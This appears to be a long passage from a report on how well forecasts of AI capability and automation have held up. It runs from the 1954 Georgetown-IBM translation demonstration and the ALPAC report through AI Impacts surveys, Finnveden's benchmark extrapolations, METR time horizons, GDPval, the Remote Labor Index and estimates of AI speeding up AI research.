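Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He thought scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules. According to Plumb (1954) in the New York Times, IBM's Cuthbert Hurd said the company would now design a dedicated translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years.

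The machine had a perfect score, so the forecast's error was in misjudging the task. The six rules covered every word in every test sentence because the same linguists had prepared both the sentences and the rules. The test showed that a computer could follow those rules, but not how many rules Russian needs. The small dictionary also hid most of the difficulty. With 250 words there are 62,500 possible pairs of neighbouring words, and with 50,000 words there are 2.5 billion. Most pairs need no special treatment, but a method that picks a word's meaning from the word before it has far more cases to get right with the larger dictionary.

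Dostert's own statements were more careful than the publicity. He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. The demonstration still led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

### The ALPAC report

The five years Dostert had forecast passed without a working system. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output. The corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translation, according to Pierce (1965).

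John Pierce chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. All three had funded translation research for about a decade. The committee decided that most of this research had a practical aim, so it asked whether machines were likely to cut costs, improve performance or meet a real need.

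ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found little unmet need for translation. Of 3,000 papers sampled from *Physics Abstracts*, 76% were in English. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The chapter *The Crucial Problems of Translation* begins "There is no emergency in the field of translation" and names quality, speed and cost as the real problems.

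The committee also looked at what machines could do about those problems. The appendices to its report contain cost estimates, a comparison of post-editing with ordinary translation, and an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll on rating the quality of translations. According to Hutchins (1996), Carroll's experiment was as influential as the report.

The conclusion on cost, as Nelson (1967) summarised it in *Science*, was that uncorrected machine translation was much cheaper than human translation but not good enough, while correcting it cost more than many satisfactory human translations. In other words, post-editing pays only if

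cost of machine output + cost of correcting it < cost of human translation

and in the 1960s it usually didn't. In Merali's 2024 experiment it clearly did.

ALPAC was right about the systems it examined. Pierce's forecast that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect" also held up well. He later wrote that "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past", which fairly describes what went wrong in 1954.

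The committee overlooked how widely machine translation might be adopted. It judged the need for translation by the number of jobs for translators and by what American scientists had to read, so it counted mainly text that somebody would pay a person to translate. Hardly any of the text that Google Translate or eBay handles is of that kind. The omission had little effect on the committee's advice, because the agencies it advised mostly wanted Russian science and computing was expensive at the time. But a forecaster who took the 1966 market as the limit of demand would have badly underestimated how much people would use translation once it became nearly free.

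### The 2016 survey

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would be until each of 32 narrow tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible" for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs would need less than a year to get a system to do it, whether or not any lab chose to.

The translation milestone was to match a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages. The transcription milestone was to match "a typical human" at transcribing speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment". The table shows the median answers, converted to calendar years. The last column gives the verdicts of a researcher who scored the survey in February 2023.

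| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Met by February 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | No |
| Transcribe as well as a typical person | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Yes |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human staff | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | No |
| Translate a language that is new to the system | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | No |

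By the scorer's reading, the survey's answers implied that about 9 of the 32 tasks should have been feasible by then, and 10 were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The researchers' score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to become feasible 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

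So the researchers did slightly better than guessing, with no obvious bias towards early or late dates. The wording of the questions also affected their forecasts. Their answers implied later dates when they were asked for the probability that transcription would be feasible within a given number of years than when they were asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability. The median of 2026 therefore depends partly on how the question was worded.

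### Disagreement over whether the milestones had been met

Another writer, who had been working on a similar project, initially planned to reverse the verdicts on both translation and transcription. They counted translation as achieved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. On transcription, they cited Beaver's article on human parity and thought the systems were still well short of the best professionals.

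The transcription dispute arose because the writer had misremembered the question, which asked about a typical person rather than the best transcribers. The writer withdrew the objection. Another reader tried OpenAI's Whisper and found that it correctly wrote "Hyderabad" where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". The reader thought Whisper did worse than a typical person on a noisy recording with varied accents, but considered the question close. Everyone had access to the same published error rates, but these couldn't settle the question because nobody had measured a typical person under those conditions.

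On translation, the scorer asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they could translate web pages better than AI. The scorer also noted that *Le Monde* had journalists edit the machine-assisted translations in its English edition, and that an organisation still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese. The friends' opinions are weak evidence about how well AI can translate. The other two examples are mostly evidence about adoption, because an employer may keep paying people for years after a machine could do as well. The scorer acknowledged that businesses might be lagging behind.

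These judgments matter a lot to the result. The scorer rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities, so translation and transcription both counted as 10% forecasts. A 10% forecast adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total if the event happened and 0.01 if it didn't. Changing one verdict therefore moves the average over 32 tasks by

0.8 / 32 = 0.025

which is more than half of the researchers' lead over someone who answered 50% to everything. Reversing both verdicts, as the other writer first intended, would have left the Brier score exactly the same. Two people could disagree about both translation and transcription and still report the same accuracy.

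Rounding also made the translation forecast look worse than it was. The scorer checked what the researchers had expected after 5.5 years, to allow a year for building the system. A straight line between their 10% chance at three years and 50% chance at seven years gives about 35% at 5.5 years.

In the 2025 WMT ratings, the best machines outscored the human references in most language pairs, and an untrained bilingual person would presumably have done worse than those references. Machines had therefore almost certainly met the translation milestone for widely used languages by 2025, no more than about two years after the median forecast date.

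It is less clear whether machines have reached the transcription milestone. The best systems are now about as accurate on varied conversation as professionals were on the CallHome calls, and untrained people would probably make more errors than professionals. However, accuracy still varies widely between accents. Machines have probably reached the milestone, close to the median date of 2026, if "a variety of accents" means an average over speakers, but they may not have if it means every common accent.

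The researchers were too optimistic about telephone banking. They gave it a 90% chance of being feasible by 2026, yet automated phone agents still mishear details that a human would get right. They probably misjudged the task, expecting good speech recognition and good language software to be enough for a good service.

### Later waves of the survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. The median forecast for writing a song good enough for the top forty fell from about ten years to five, and for answering open-ended questions well from ten years to about three. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date for the song moved from 2026 to about 2027, and the date for the questions only from 2026 to about 2025. ChatGPT met several milestones within months that the median forecast had put years away, and AI could already do at least one of the forecast tasks when the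 survey came out.

Forecasts changed far more in the 2023 survey. The date by which researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Researchers seem to have reacted more to a product they could try themselves than to the benchmark results that preceded it. The fairly good 2016 forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of reliable judgment, since researchers in 2022 did not anticipate events only months away.

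### Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden based his forecasts on test results instead of opinions. OpenAI had published the scores of eight language models of different sizes, the largest of them GPT-3, on benchmarks that included translation. Finnveden extended those scores to larger models.

1. Put every benchmark on the same scale, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for the best possible performance.
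2. Plot the scores against each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and fit a curve.
3. Use published scaling laws to estimate how large a model, how much text and how much compute it would take to reach a lower loss.

The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 2.2, roughly that of a model the size of GPT-2, corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. Plotting scores against size would have made the small models look too good and larger ones less worthwhile, so Finnveden used loss instead.

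The first step is awkward for translation because nobody knows the highest possible BLEU score. Finnveden "somewhat arbitrarily" guessed a ceiling of 55. A system that scores 40 is 73% of the way to that ceiling, but it would be 57% of the way to a ceiling of 70. The guess therefore affects how soon translation appears to be solved, although it has less effect on the average across all the benchmarks.

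Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and considered the S-curves the more sensible middle estimate. From these, Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices, and thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough. Finnveden expected better software and cheaper hardware to bring the cost of that larger amount down to perhaps $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

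### How the curves held up

Google published results for PaLM, a much larger model, in 2022. Finnveden reported in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) that PaLM's average performance was right on the curve. Some groups of benchmarks were above their own curves and others below, so the match depends partly on how the groups are weighted. Finnveden also pointed out that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the curve, so its result looks slightly disappointing.

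A second update in 2023 added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4's average again matched the trend, but OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, none of them a translation test. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions and worse on two tests of reading and common sense.

This is a good record for a simple method, but it covers only the beginning of the forecast's range. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 60 times as many. The original forecast covered increases of a thousandfold to a millionfold. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly solved by 2023, and an S-curve that levels off at 100% can't be far wrong about a score already near 100%.

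The third step did less well. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla research showed that the scaling laws Finnveden had used were based on models trained inefficiently, on too little text for their size. Developers could reach the same loss with less compute, so the original curves had overstated the compute needed for high scores. This error was in predicting the score, and it biased the forecast toward expecting progress too late.

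### The jobs that would become automatable

Finnveden expected near-perfect benchmark scores to be "more than sufficient" for automating three kinds of work from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. Rolling out this automation could still take years, and Finnveden didn't think this level of ability would automate most of the economy.

- Research assistance has come out best. The examples were correcting grammar, finding references, summarising papers, and writing or checking routine code. General-purpose models do all of these in 2026, and much harder programming as well.
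- Customer service and telemarketing are partly automated. Software can hold the conversation and handle many requests, but mishearing is still a problem, as it is in telephone banking.
- Personal assistance meant scheduling, routine emails, shopping and booking appointments. Models can do much of this when they have access to the right accounts and services. How many people trust them with it is a separate question, and the benchmark curves had no bearing on it.

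The forecast was therefore largely right about which abilities would arrive, but too confident that a model with high scores on these tests could "quite easily" do the work. By 2023 models were close to the ceiling on several of the tests, yet Amazon had not begun to replace Alexa's old design, and software that could reliably complete a booking still needed much more development.

### The debate over what the benchmarks meant

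A natural-language processing researcher made many of these points in the comments under Finnveden's post. The researcher argued that benchmark scores might matter less than whether a model was reliable enough, fitted into other software, and produced output that someone could be held accountable for. On this view, either useful automation required near-perfect performance, or the models were already good enough and something else was limiting their use.

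The researcher illustrated accountability with a journalist, who decides what is newsworthy, builds relationships with sources and works for a publisher that answers for the result. Finnveden accepted that a scaled-up GPT-3 couldn't do such a job. But he doubted that accountability was a serious obstacle to more routine work, and asked for examples outside criminal justice. Translation for hospitals is one, and the researcher was right about jobs like this, where accountability matters most. Finnveden was right about most translation, since nobody vouches for most of what Google Translate produces.

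Finnveden thought an error rate of 0.1–1% would be fine for ordering cheap goods. At those rates, someone who ordered every day would get a wrong order between once every three years and about four times a year. Finnveden also pointed out that people already relied on Google Translate and spell-checkers, which were right less than 99% of the time. The eBay results support this, since shoppers could easily ignore a bad translation.

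The argument is weaker when a task has many parts. If a phone agent must get ten details right and has a 99% chance with each, it completes only

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

of calls without a mistake. It is weaker still when the user can't see the error, as with an invented finding in a medical note. The error rate that people will tolerate depends on how cheaply they can notice and undo a mistake, and neither side of the debate could have read that off a benchmark.

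Finnveden and the researcher disagreed most clearly about integration. Finnveden expected that once a model could handle the ambiguities of ordinary language, connecting it to other software would take less than a year of engineering. The researcher thought this was often the hardest part. A customer-service worker deals with badly designed computer systems and company rules, and someone would have to turn all of that into a form a model could use. Once that was done, a web page might serve customers just as well as a talking machine.

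The researcher was right about the next few years, when engineers still had to connect voice assistants to each new kind of request by hand. But the researcher also doubted that a language model would ever simply understand what its user meant, and on this point Finnveden has largely turned out to be right. Many later models can work out an unfamiliar request and operate software designed for people, so companies no longer have to rebuild everything around the models first. Finnveden had suggested this possibility, arguing that a program's technical interface could be no harder for a machine to use than the one made for humans.

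The researcher's objection to "human-level" scores also still holds. On many language benchmarks, the people who write the answers disagree, partly because they see each question without the context they would have in a real job. Their answers are therefore unreliable, and a model that matches their average can be unreliable too. Finnveden replied that a model which had seen only a few examples of each test couldn't have learned its quirks, so high scores on many tests at once should carry over to other tasks of similar difficulty. This was a good argument about the breadth of a model's abilities, and the success of general-purpose models has supported it. But it couldn't be used to predict whether the remaining errors would be minor, like getting a restaurant order wrong, or serious, like getting a patient's allergy wrong.

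## Time horizons, office tasks and freelance projects: the same test for general AI

Finnveden's 2020 forecast relied on short language tests. Forecasters can now use tests of longer tasks, including freelance projects that clients paid for. Scores on these tests have risen very quickly. AI does less well on the work people actually give it, though those results are improving too.

| Measure | Material | Early result | Later result |
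| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks that a program can mark | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Office tasks written by professionals | As good as a professional's work or better in just under half of comparisons (September 2025) | About 71% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | 2.5% of projects done acceptably (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

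### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon of one hour means that an AI agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
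2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 0.86, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one. This value of b is fairly realistic, because METR originally found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

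The agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so it doesn't itself work for an hour. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

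The human times come from people who are new to the project, so the horizons are longer than they would be if insiders had been timed. METR once gave contractors some tasks that its own staff had done in their normal work, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At that ratio, an insider might finish a one-hour task in 3 to 12 minutes.

### How reliable the curve is

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months since March 2025 implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The paper's doubling time may be shorter because the tasks changed or because recent models have improved faster.

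The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the forecast date of any milestone by only about four months.

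A second re-analysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A slight improvement in a model could therefore move its time horizon through that range very quickly. Some of the apparent progress up to early 2025 probably came from such slight improvements. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so this problem has little effect on the recent trend.

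Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

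Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how this noise can mislead a forecaster. In January, Cotra extended the trend and guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too low. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

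### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months, reaching that level in autumn 2028. It is much harder to tell what an AI with a one-year horizon could replace than to calculate this date.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has struggled to base forecasts on time horizons. Its main early milestone was an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called the time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting that milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo had just lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo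 and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the weaknesses of extrapolating time horizons "huge", since possibly no finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The trend in speech recognition scores would have had the same limits. In 2013, a forecaster could have extended the scores on a speech test to make a decent estimate for 2015, but those scores would have given no reason to expect rapid progress in reading comprehension after 2016. By 2018, models had passed the human score on a reading test but were still useless for most tasks. METR's method improves on this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, so the trend can continue after any one test is saturated, but it still mainly covers software tasks.

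The length of the time horizon can be very different for other work. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), but they were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that rate, the gap is a delay of about three years.

Tasks that need judgment may have no clear trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train on them directly.

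### Programmers using AI

In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, the early-2025 models slowed them down by 19%, which few people would have predicted from METR's time-horizon curve. The developers had expected to save time, and afterwards most still thought they had.

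The best models at the time had a time horizon of about an hour, so they could do many software tasks. But these developers were insiders, who might need only a few minutes for what METR would call a one-hour task. They also had to read and correct what the model wrote, as translators do when they post-edit a poor draft.

In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up trial. Developers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The trial had also become hard to run, because many developers didn't want to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI was useful to them, and since they probably held back the tasks on which it helped most, the real gain was likely larger than the trial measured.

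Another study looked at code quality using SWE-bench, a popular test in which an AI fixes a problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected half of the fixes that had passed, usually for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The agents could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, so maintainers would have accepted some of the rejected fixes after another round of review.

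People still bought the tools. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by April 2026. The models in the 2025 trial are long out of date, so its 19% result is very weak evidence of how current agents affect a programmer's work.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The best recent evidence on real work comes from the companies that build the models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its agents did on tasks from its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

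| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. Each curve has only two points, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that the trend in real research work is not much slower than METR's. The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

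Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds a bigger gap. He converts scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons and gets 26.7 hours for the best models of September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. For the models OpenAI was using, the gap is 33 times.

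Naam's criticism applies more to the extrapolations than to METR's measurements. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success, and its 80% horizon would be closer to five hours if the old ratio still holds. But Naam is right that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown slowly. The curves fitted above put it at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

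One reason may be that some tasks are impossible to complete unaided, however good the agent is. The instructions may be wrong, or the next step may need a colleague's decision. Suppose this is true of 15% of tasks. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at

0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 94%

of the possible ones. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed at every other task, and no amount of progress could lift it above 80%. Naam discusses this objection. It affects the 50% horizon much less, since the agent would need only 59% of the possible tasks.

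Context probably explains more of the gap at 50%. If insiders work 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors, 27 hours of contractor time is 1.5 to 5.4 hours of insider time, a range that includes OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The speed ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, though, because a contractor who spends days on a project gets to know it. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

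Success also varies widely by task. The agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers still use them heavily. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top users run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, said that agents could now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It also cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures such as the amount of code written. It reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this counts running time, including failed attempts.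 The figure is therefore closer to a measure of use, like the number of Alexa requests, than to a measure of benefit, like the minutes a doctor saves.

OpenAI is an unusually favourable place to use AI. Its staff know the models well, pay nothing for them personally, and need no regulator's permission to use them. The gap between 27 hours and about two hours therefore comes mostly from the difference between test tasks and real tasks. At a hospital or a bank, slow adoption would widen the gap further.

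### GDPval and ordinary office work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to cover a much wider range of jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals then compared a model's version with a human's without knowing which was which.

The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model that is as good as the professionals scores above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, for example, it wins 40% and ties 20%, for a score of 60%. The best model at the release scored just under 50%, so it was still behind the professionals. Less than three months later, GPT-5.2 scored about 71%, which is parity or better for any plausible share of ties.

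Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that if any benchmark was going to be a leading indicator of automation, it should have been GDPval, which experts built at great expense from realistic work. Yet when models matched professionals on it, the economic effects remained muted. Ho's explanation is that a benchmark must be quick to run and mark, so its tasks have to be "clean", meaning self-contained with a clear end. But workers in real jobs often have to find out what the task is.

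Ho therefore gave AI three pieces of real work from Epoch in early 2026 and judged whether the results were good enough to use.

| Task | Result | Ho's date for a 50% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | It ran, but gave wrong predictions and lacked features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that Ho would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
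| Move a finished article onto two websites | The text reached one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The third task is the dullest and takes Ho about two hours. A time horizon for software would have suggested it was the easiest. Three tasks and one judge are far too few for a general conclusion, and the agents Ho used are already old. But asking "would I use this?" measures usefulness better than asking "is this as good as the other version?", because the answer takes into account the work of repairing a nearly good result, which ALPAC found to be decisive for translation in the 1960s.

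Ho adds that the job would not end if AI passed all three tests. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, the staff would spend their time on follow-up questions during the conversation. Forecasts that equate a job with one task will therefore tend to be too early.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the closest of these measures to paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the original test, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

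A rise like this can change behaviour quite suddenly. Suppose a client can either hire a freelancer or try an agent first, check the result, and hire the freelancer only if it is bad. Trying the agent first is cheaper if

chance of success > (cost of agent + cost of checking) / cost of freelancer

With invented prices of $10 for the agent, $40 for checking its work and $200 for a freelancer, trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At a success rate of 2.5% or 21%, hiring the freelancer directly costs less. At 41.3%, trying the agent first saves about $33 per project on average. The threshold depends mostly on the cost of checking, so it is low for an animation that the client can watch and much higher for a building plan in which an error may be hidden.

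The index can also understate usefulness, because it counts a nearly finished project as a failure even if a freelancer could finish it in an hour. Machine translation was similarly useful to professional translators long before clients could accept its output unedited.

Freelance marketplaces would be a good place to look for an effect, since translators there lost work within months of better systems appearing. Measures of business as a whole change more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16% of employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter. In the survey McKinsey published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

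McKinsey's flat figure is only weak evidence that the scores are misleading. A firm whose benefit grew from small last year to large this year counts the same in both years. The companies also answered before the autumn's models came out, and even in the fastest cases, translators' employment took about a year to respond to better machine translation.

### Abilities that have no curve yet

Ho's argument suggests that extrapolation makes AI's effects look closer than they are, while *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that it makes them look too small. Erdil accepts that trends are a good guide to tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but expects most of the future economic value to come from tasks that AI can't do yet, which have no trend to extend.

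Past forecasts support this. A 2013 study by Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers spelled out in rules. Later in the decade, economists described AI as cheap prediction, because that was what it then did best. Neither description allowed for a program that answers questions or writes code. Erdil makes the same criticism of Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by 0.7%, an estimate that Merali adapted using the translation experiments. The figure may be fair for slightly better chatbots, but it assumes that the list of tasks will stay much the same for ten years.

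The Remote Labor Index is a good example from after Erdil wrote. Useful performance came about a year after a score of 2.5%. That single score showed no trend, and a cautious forecaster might have expected useful performance to take many years.

Erdil's alternative is to reason from the human brain, which shows what a learning system can do with a known amount of computing. Developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, so what they lack is a good enough algorithm. Evolution needed at most about 10⁴⁵ calculations to find one. Erdil supposes that developers have spent up to 10³⁰ so far, and that the required total is equally likely to lie in any of the 15 tenfold steps between. If spending grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those steps:

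3 / 15 = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance is significantly higher because developers can use more computing power to make up for a worse algorithm. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every step is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. The calculation is a reason not to dismiss sudden new abilities, but it is less useful for predicting when they will appear.

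General AI differs most from the older systems in that progress on one task can carry over to others. Better BLEU scores brought better translation, but no one expected a translation system to learn other kinds of task. A general-purpose model that improves at programming may also improve at data analysis or spreadsheets, so one score can understate the model's total effect. This carryover can also make any one forecast harder, because nobody knows in advance which tasks will improve next.

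### Whether AI can supply what is missing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon that transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want to find out which parts of drug testing could be made faster, and to reform the institutions responsible.

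*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the same authors published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also changed a great deal. The history of translation and speech recognition supports the comparison so far. Hospitals kept their interpreters, and Alexa's owners kept setting timers, because better scores did not provide accountability or connect the device to a restaurant's booking system.

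General AI can remove some of these obstacles itself. A programming agent can write the software that connects it to a booking system, which a speech recogniser couldn't do. If missing software was the main reason that earlier systems went unused, the delay should be much shorter this time.

AI can do much less about legal requirements or the months that a drug trial takes. It might help to write a better rule or design a shorter trial, but other people must agree to it. So the delay will probably vary more between industries than it did for translation, and be shortest at software firms and among the longest at hospitals.

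### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's case for early dates depends on a feedback loop. An AI that does AI research might help its developers invent the next one, and each improvement could then make the next arrive sooner. Translation and speech recognition never had this loop, since a better translation system did not help its developers invent its successor.

Its main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that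 happening by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

They responded by forecasting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

- A straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good research directions, gives July or September 2027.
- An exponential extension of how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
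- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate, gives February 2027.

The agreement between these dates means less than it seems to, because the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff report. Staff reports may be unreliable, since developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. When a model gives an observation a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. An acceleration of 1.3 times, at the bottom of METR's range, would call for a much smaller revision.

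Still, an outside group with unusual access did find a large acceleration, and OpenAI's figures show agents completing more of its research tasks every few months. The main disagreement is over the part of research that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

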